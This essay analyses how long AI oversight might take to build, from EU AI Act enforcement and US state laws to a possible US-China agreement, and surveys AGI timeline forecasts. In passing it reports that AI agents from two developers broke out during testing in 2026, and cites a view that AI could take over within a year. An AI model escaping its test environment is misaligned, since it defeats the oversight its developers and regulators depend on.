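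The length of the wait depends heavily on the starting date. The wait for the 1938 drug law was 59 years counted from the first broad bill, five years from the bill that became law, or eight months from the elixir deaths. It was 90 years if the count starts in 1848, when Congress banned imports of adulterated drugs. For banking, the table starts with Lehman's collapse, but in 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the agency that regulates futures trading, had publicly questioned whether the derivatives market needed stricter rules. Two years later, Congress responded by largely exempting that market from regulation. Counted from 1998, the wait for Dodd-Frank was 12 years. The wait for an AI regulator could likewise be counted from the first warnings about superintelligence decades ago, from ChatGPT in 2022 or from the break-ins of 2026.

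The most important difference may be that society survived these disasters and could learn from them. The elixir killed about 100 people, but inspectors could then collect nearly every remaining bottle. Millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the 2008 crisis, but governments could still write new rules afterward. If people lost control of an AI system, a law passed eight months later, as the 1938 drug law was, would probably be too late.

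## How long does each step of building AI oversight take?

A government can set up an AI testing team in a year or two, but a regulator that can block an AI model is likely to take three to eight years. The European Union took more than five years to go from the first draft of its AI Act to having that power, which it has not yet used.

Before anyone can start building oversight, somebody has to recognise the problem, which can take months or decades. Once a government decides to act, officials draft a law and the legislature passes it. An agency or standards body then writes the detailed rules, while the regulator hires staff and gains access to AI companies' models. The regulator can bring its first case only after these steps.

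### How long laws and rules usually take

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the text. From 2019 to 2024, reaching agreement took 17 months on average when they agreed at the first reading and 39 months when they needed a second, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Each US Congress lasts two years, and any bill it has not passed by then expires, so the sponsors have to start again.

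Laws often leave the details to an agency, and an American agency takes about two and a half years to issue an economically significant rule, counting from the rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda. The Environmental Protection Agency takes almost four. These figures come from a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, summarised in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Formal review by the White House office that people often blame for delays took up only 3% to 9% of the time. The rest is some mixture of technical difficulty, required procedure and politics, and nobody has good evidence on the proportions.

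Workplace safety standards are probably a closer model for AI, because they set technical limits on a hazard and companies often challenge them in court. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, found that American standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Congress had set deadlines for nine of the 58 standards examined, and OSHA, the workplace safety agency, finished those in half the time on average, according to Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*. Congress may have set deadlines mainly for standards that already had strong support, so the deadlines may explain only part of the difference.

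An agency can move much faster if it already has the legal power it needs. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department published restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and all of them took effect within two weeks. Congress had passed the underlying law in 2018.

### The EU AI Act from draft to enforcement

The AI Act has two main sets of duties. One covers general-purpose models, including those from frontier developers. The other covers "high-risk" systems, which companies either use for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, or build into regulated products, such as toys.

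| Date | Milestone | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 4.3 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5.3 |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems in regulated products begin | 7.3 |

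Drafting the EU's AI Act took about 14 months, counting from the European Commission's policy paper of February 2020. Passing it took another 38 months, more than twice the average for a law agreed at first reading. One reason was the rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added after ChatGPT appeared. France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules for the most capable models in November 2023, but negotiators reached a deal the next month.

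Legislators deliberately left two years between the Act's entry into force and its enforcement against general-purpose models, nearly two-fifths of the time from proposal to enforcement. They gave developers a year to prepare for their duties, then another year before the Commission could punish anyone. In the first year, independent experts wrote a code of practice explaining how developers could comply. They finished it in July 2025, ten weeks late but just before the duties began, and most of the relevant developers signed. In the second year, the AI Office collected information from developers and prepared to use its powers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

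The technical standards for high-risk systems went much worse. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver them by April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) shows that the deadline later moved to August 2026, the month most high-risk duties were due to begin. The standards were the first of their kind, participants from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. In October 2025 the two bodies handed the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. They also agreed to skip the usual final vote if the public consultation went well, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains.

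Many national governments were late too. The Act relies on national authorities to supervise most high-risk systems, and in August 2026 the Commission was still reminding governments to appoint and properly fund these authorities (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties, mentions delays in the standards and in national preparations. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of those duties would have begun.

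Amending the AI Act took only eight months from the Commission's proposal, although Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* had predicted that it would be hard. The amendment gave companies more time, which is usually easier to agree on than new duties, but it also added one tough rule, a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applied from December 2, 2026, less than a year after such images, made with Elon Musk's AI system Grok, led the Commission to investigate his platform X (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It was quick partly because it was narrow, like the American vaccine law of 1902.

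### Has the AI Act restrained a model yet?

By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly ordered any developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under the AI Act, and it had announced no fines. But it had started quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case.

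OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which three nonprofits and others urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

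The Commission may not have the power to punish the break-ins. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't cover the incidents. If the Commission tries to punish either company, a court will probably have to decide whether the Act applies, and European courts often take years.

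Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models has 36 people. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The nonprofit Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

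Four months without a penalty is normal for a new European law. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, began applying to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the first fine under it came in December 2025. The first fines under the Digital Markets Act came sooner, 13 months after its main duties began.

The European Commission could act faster in an emergency. Under procedural rules it adopted in July 2026, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets it demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have. If these powers work as written, the first serious order could come within weeks of an alarming discovery.

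In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, on privacy grounds, to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The authority could act just four months after ChatGPT's release because it could rely on the EU's general privacy law. That law was proposed in January 2012 and did not apply until May 2018, more than six years later.

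### Faster cases in Britain and America

Britain set up an AI testing body within months because doing so required no new law. The government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, gave it £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it that June. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. By June 2024, about 14 months after the first announcement, the institute had tested an Anthropic model before release. It still has no legal power more than three years after its founding.

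California passed a law almost as quickly. SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it seven months later. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025. The law that passed, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, just under two years after SB 1047 was introduced and 15 months after the veto. The veto may have helped, because legislators learned from it roughly what the governor would accept.

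New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after it was introduced. The governor then took six months to negotiate changes and sign it, and it does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. That law also takes effect in January 2027, but its independent audits do not start until 2028 because the auditors will need that time to settle on their methods.

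The state laws were quick partly because they leave out slow steps. The companies write most of the safety rules themselves, and California relies mainly on its attorney general, whose office already existed.

### Which steps can run at once?

Drafting has to come before passing, and a regulator cannot give a binding order until it has a law behind it. But hiring and rule-writing can happen together once the law has passed. If drafting takes *d* years, passing *p*, writing rules *r*, hiring and gaining access *h*, and the first enforcement *e*, the build time *b* is

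*b* = *d* + *p* + max(*r*, *h*) + *e*

When rule-writing and hiring happen at the same time, only the slower one affects the total time. If hiring takes a year and writing the rules takes six months, writing the rules faster won't shorten the total.

A government can also start some steps early, which makes *h* smaller in the formula. The Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, months before the AI Act took effect, and collected information from developers before it could require them to provide it. Britain already has experienced testers who could presumably work for a regulator as soon as Parliament created one.

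Starting on standards early is riskier because the law may still change. The Commission asked for its standards a year before the AI Act was final, then had to issue a new request in 2025 because the Act had changed. The committee could study the technical problems in the meantime, but it could not finish the standards until the law's text was settled.

### Three estimates

The low end of each range below is for a determined government with some luck, and the high end is for one that moves at a more ordinary pace. The ranges are judgements based on the cases above, and they leave out the years before a government decides to act.

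| Years needed for | Testing body without legal power | Regulator able to block a model | Mature regulator with tested standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and passing a law | 0 | 1.5–4 | 1.5–4 |
| Rules or standards, and hiring | 1–2 | 1–2.5 | 3.5–7 |
| Enforcement | 0 | 0.5–1.5 | 2–4 |
| Total | 1–2 | 3–8 | 7–15 |

The estimate for a testing body assumes that ministers can create it with existing powers and that developers cooperate. Britain's 14 months is near the fast end.

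In the fast case, a law creating a regulator that can block a model would take six months to draft and a year to pass. Officials would spend another year hiring staff and writing short rules, then issue the first binding order six months later. In the slow case, drafting would take a year, passing the law three years, and writing the rules two and a half years, which is the American average. Bringing a case and surviving the first court challenge would take another 18 months. The EU fits this range of three to eight years. Counting from the 2020 policy paper, it has spent nearly seven years on the AI Act and has not yet issued an order against a model.

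A mature regulator also needs standards that engineers can apply consistently, and enough experience to know which ones work. The European standards will have taken about three and a half years if the first arrive by the end of 2026, and American workplace safety standards take about seven years on average. The regulator can bring its first cases before the standards are finished. The least certain part of the estimate is the final two to four years, when the regulator would be using the standards, losing some arguments in court and fixing mistakes.

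A disaster could speed up some steps. If a bill were ready and Congress passed it as quickly as the Patriot Act, in about six weeks, the fast estimate for creating a regulator able to block a model would fall from three years to a little over a year and a half. Most of the remaining time would be spent hiring staff, and Congress could do little to speed that up even if it provided the money.

All three estimates also assume that the attempt succeeds. California spent seven months on SB 1047 before its governor vetoed it, and succeeded with another bill the next year. A failed federal bill could easily delay a law by two years, the length of a Congress.

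## How long might an international agreement take?

A worldwide treaty limiting AGI development would probably take 6 to 12 years from the first serious proposal. The United States and China could exchange promises within a year and might have a verifiable agreement in three to five years, but only if both wanted one. They have begun to talk about AI risks, but neither has committed to slowing down.

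### Why national checks may not be enough

A national regulator has much less power outside its own country. A developer that disliked the rules at home could train its next model abroad without moving any chips, because companies rent out computing power over the internet. For example, Chinese organisations can rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on this on November 16, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can also run it in countries that have no AI law.

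Governments, like companies, fear that restraint would help their rivals. On September 13, Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Nobody can fine a superpower for racing the way a government can fine a company, so an international agreement has to be one that each government would rather keep than break.

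### Nuclear and biological weapons

The table shows how long each agreement took, from the year a government first seriously proposed it to the year it took effect. As with national regulators, some starting dates are debatable.

| Agreement | Proposal | Signing | Entry into force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for control of atomic energy | 1946 | Never | Never | – |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1953 | 1956 | 1957 | 4 |
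| Partial nuclear test ban | 1954 | 1963 | 1963 | 9 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 12 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1972 | 1975 | 7 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1983 | 1987 | 1989 | 6 |

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onward, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first and agree on controls afterwards.

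Either plan would have left one side vulnerable. The American plan would have required the Soviets to stop trying to build a bomb while America still had some, and the Soviet plan would have required America to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The International Atomic Energy Agency took only four years to create because it required little of the powerful countries. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953 as a way to share civilian nuclear technology. The agency helped countries build reactors and checked that they did not use that help to make weapons, while the superpowers kept their arsenals. It was founded 11 years after the Baruch Plan and was much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed.

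The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Ireland first suggested in 1958, bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The five countries that had already tested them only had to promise to negotiate about disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text together, because neither wanted more nuclear powers. China and France, two of those five, did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

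### Why the ozone agreement was quick

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. The Montreal Protocol came into force 15 years after their paper, but only six years after the first serious proposal for worldwide limits, which Finland, Norway and Sweden made in 1983. The final negotiations began in December 1986, a year and a half after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and lasted nine months.

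It helped that few companies made CFCs, because a handful of governments could then regulate most of the industry. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. AI is at least as concentrated. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips they use.

In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes for CFCs ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. American producers then began to support international limits, partly because they preferred them to American rules that their foreign rivals could ignore. AGI has no comparable substitute. Narrower AI systems could do some of the same work, such as finding new drugs, but they would not satisfy a company hoping to automate most jobs.

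Compliance was fairly easy to measure, because countries reported how much they produced and traded, and scientists could measure CFCs in the air. Even so, emissions of one banned CFC rose for about five years before scientists reported the increase in 2018. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The delay did limited damage to the ozone layer, but a similar delay in detecting AI development could decide the race to AGI.

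The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them within a year, and later stopped selling CFCs to them. America and its allies could do something similar with chips, but a penalty encourages a country to join only if joining ends the penalty. America already restricts chip sales to China and has not publicly offered to relax the restrictions in return for a slowdown. The threat may also be weakening. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

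The biggest difference may be that protecting the ozone layer was worth the cost even for a country acting alone. American officials estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent by cutting CFCs, whatever other countries did. If leaders became equally convinced that their own race to AGI endangered them, they would have reason to slow down even if they didn't trust other countries to do the same, but Trump, at least, doesn't seem convinced.

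The Montreal Protocol also started modestly. The 1987 text required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. Governments could tighten an AI agreement in the same way, provided the first version came early enough for later versions to matter.

### AI summits and the United Nations

Four international AI summits between 2023 and 2026 gave no one the power to restrain a developer. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The summits then moved away from safety. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and the United States and Britain declined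 to sign its declaration. A year later, New Delhi hosted an "AI Impact Summit".

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts review evidence but may not tell governments what to do. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The dialogue's first session is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military uses of AI.

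Negotiators at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, took about two years to write a binding AI treaty, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024. But the treaty lets governments exempt national security and largely excludes research, so it would hardly affect a company developing AGI on its own servers.

Glenn (2026), a futurist who chairs a panel on AGI for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, wants a UN convention to define levels of risk and limit AGI development. He also wants the UN to study creating an AGI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he expects AGI to be much harder to govern because "Uranium cannot re-write its own atomic code". He argues that such an agency must exist before AGI is released on the internet, and he cites an industry view that AGI could arrive in three to five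 years. The atomic agency took four years to set up, and it did not have to restrain its most powerful members.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Talks between the United States and China matter more than the summits, because they could slow most of the leading developers. Fudan University traces the official contacts to November 2023, when the two presidents agreed in San Francisco to start a dialogue on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no sign of a substantive agreement. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years then passed without another official dialogue (Xiao, 2026).

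The pace picked up in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't specifically about superintelligence.

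Bessent said that before the next summit, the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

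Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The Chinese state news agency's account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a military pledge. The pledge may be real, but so far only the US side has described it publicly.

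### How China answered the calls to slow down

China's foreign ministry reacted angrily when reporters asked about Amodei's September essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei wanted China to cooperate on worldwide limits, but he also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked America to keep restricting China's access to chips. Chinese officials could easily see that as a request to stay in second place.

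Chinese experts went further and saw both the American calls to slow down and the calls to keep going as ways of containing China, according to Sputnik International's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Chinese reporting. China has also been promoting its own version of international cooperation. In July it announced a plan to increase the supply of data, improve access to computing power and support open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). These measures would spread AI more widely without slowing it down.

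But Chinese officials take some of the risks seriously. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Two weeks after the foreign ministry's rebuke, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Chinese government seems open to discussing accidents and misuse but hostile to any limit that would preserve America's lead.

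### How governments could verify a limit

Verification could begin with advanced chips. Manufacturers would report their sales, and governments would declare where the chips were. Satellites could look for large undeclared data centres, and inspectors could visit the declared ones to count the chips.

A rough calculation shows why this might work. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might use 40% of that in practice. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would take about 29,000 of these chips running for 100 days. They would need roughly 40 megawatts, enough for about 30,000 American homes. A facility that large is difficult to hide, though a government could disguise it as an ordinary data centre.

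It would get easier to hide over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, about 1,100 of the same chips could be enough after three years. An agreement would therefore have to keep lowering its limits on chips, or inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing.

Inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or serving customers, without learning secrets that a rival could use. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors could later repeat small parts of the training to check the developer's account. No government has tried this on a large scale, and each side would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment.

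The nuclear record suggests that good inspections take much longer to develop than the treaty they support. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency approved a stronger system of inspections in 1997, 27 years after the treaty took effect.

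Agreements without verification are quicker to write but easier to break. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A government that remembers this may refuse to limit its AI developers until it can check on its rival's developers. When an agreement becomes possible could therefore depend on when verification is ready, and work on verification could start before the two governments agree on anything else.

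### A quick deal between two or three governments

Governments can move fast when few of them need to agree. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on a hotline and ten weeks to get it working. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the partial test ban in ten days. They had been stuck for years on how many inspections to allow, so they banned the tests that countries could mostly detect from outside and still allowed underground tests. The United States and China could similarly begin with what they can already observe, such as the construction of very large data centres.

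They may not even need a treaty, which in America requires approval by two-thirds of the Senate. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two sides could not fully verify each other's cuts, but neither was giving up weapons it badly needed.

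Recent diplomacy gives this case some support. Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May and set up an incident channel in September. On the day they met in Shenzhen, they and Russia's Vladimir Putin also announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, despite disputes over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

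A joint promise, for example to stop unsupervised AI systems from training their successors, could plausibly come within a year. A verified limit would take longer, perhaps a year or two to negotiate and another two or three to set up the reporting and inspections. These are guesses based on arms control, and they assume that both governments are trying. Other countries would matter too, because a developer could move to one outside the agreement. But two governments that controlled most leading developers and most chips could put a lot of pressure on the rest.

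### Why it might never happen

The Baruch Plan failed even though both sides had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and the advantage from winning the race to build advanced AI could be even larger. The leader doesn't want to give up its advantage, while its rival fears an agreement would make that advantage permanent. If the leader could reach superintelligence before its rival caught up, it might see little reason to bargain.

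The US and China also have little trust in each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines and restrictions on releasing models could come only after the two countries gradually build confidence, and recommends starting with narrow technical problems. That advice is sensible if AGI is decades away, but more worrying if it is five years away, since the first official AI talks took place in 2024 and the two governments are still at the stage of exchanging testing methods.

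The two sides may also think they have agreed when they haven't. After the May summit, both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the term. Vague wording can keep talks going, but inspectors can't enforce it.

Even a signed agreement may never take effect. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but 44 named countries, including the United States and China, must ratify it before it takes effect. Thirty years later, it is still not in force.

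## How fast is AI advancing, and why do AGI forecasts run from five years to a hundred?

AGI could plausibly arrive in 2027 or not until the next century. AI has been improving very quickly at programming and mathematics, but forecasters disagree about whether that speed will carry over to other kinds of work. They are also often forecasting different things.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave models the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, roughly of this form:

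*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

*P* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person would take, and the model might finish a four-hour task in minutes.

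The horizon has been doubling faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. More recently it was about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, compared with 3.3 for every seven months.

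Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Extrapolating the four-month doubling time would put the best models at 40 to 70 hours, or one to two working weeks, by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

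A tenfold increase in AI's time horizon isn't always the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has even steps like a thermometer's. Any claim that progress is speeding up therefore depends partly on the scale used.

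### Is progress speeding up?

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence that AI progress is speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times.

The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would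 exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic redacted the reasons for this guess and the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can therefore examine the trend in benchmark scores but not its cause, which matters more for forecasts.

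Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) thinks in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing power for experiments is a likely cause. Researchers who can run more experiments will make discoveries faster even without help from AI.

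Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability out of the same computing power, has accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold for a frontier model. The state's definition therefore apparently misses those models, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

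Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI had published its own record a few weeks earlier. Loss has fallen over time at both companies, but it doesn't measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, which can account for much of what makes a new model useful or dangerous.

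### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The most cited survey of AI researchers is three years old. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The 50% date was 2061 in a 2016 survey and 2060 in a similar survey in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. In the 2023 survey, it was 13 years earlier. The researchers who answered it had never used an AI agent that could work alone for hours, and many of them would probably give earlier dates now.

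Forecasts have changed even more on Metaculus, a website that tracks how accurate its users' forecasts are. In 2020 its forecasters expected AGI in about 50 years. By the end of 2024 they gave it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, though the 50% date moved slightly later in 2025. Their definition requires an AI to pass a long conversational test and assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so an AI that could do any office job but couldn't control a robot would not qualify.

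### The AI 2027 authors

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI could automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They considered that year the most likely, but their median dates were somewhat later. In September 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that his median for AGI was 2029, with a 10–20% chance that progress would hit a long plateau. One reason for the later date was a METR study in which AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers thought the assistants sped them up.

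The forecasts then moved earlier again. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027.

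On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, the group went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They now think an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff will likely arrive during 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a stricter standard than AGI, so their chance of AGI by then must be at least as high. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

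Their August model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's assessment. They deserve credit for admitting this, but their new forecast depends heavily on one estimate, and most of the evidence for it is secret. Their uncertainty before the assessment was also much wider than the headlines suggested, as the table below shows.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

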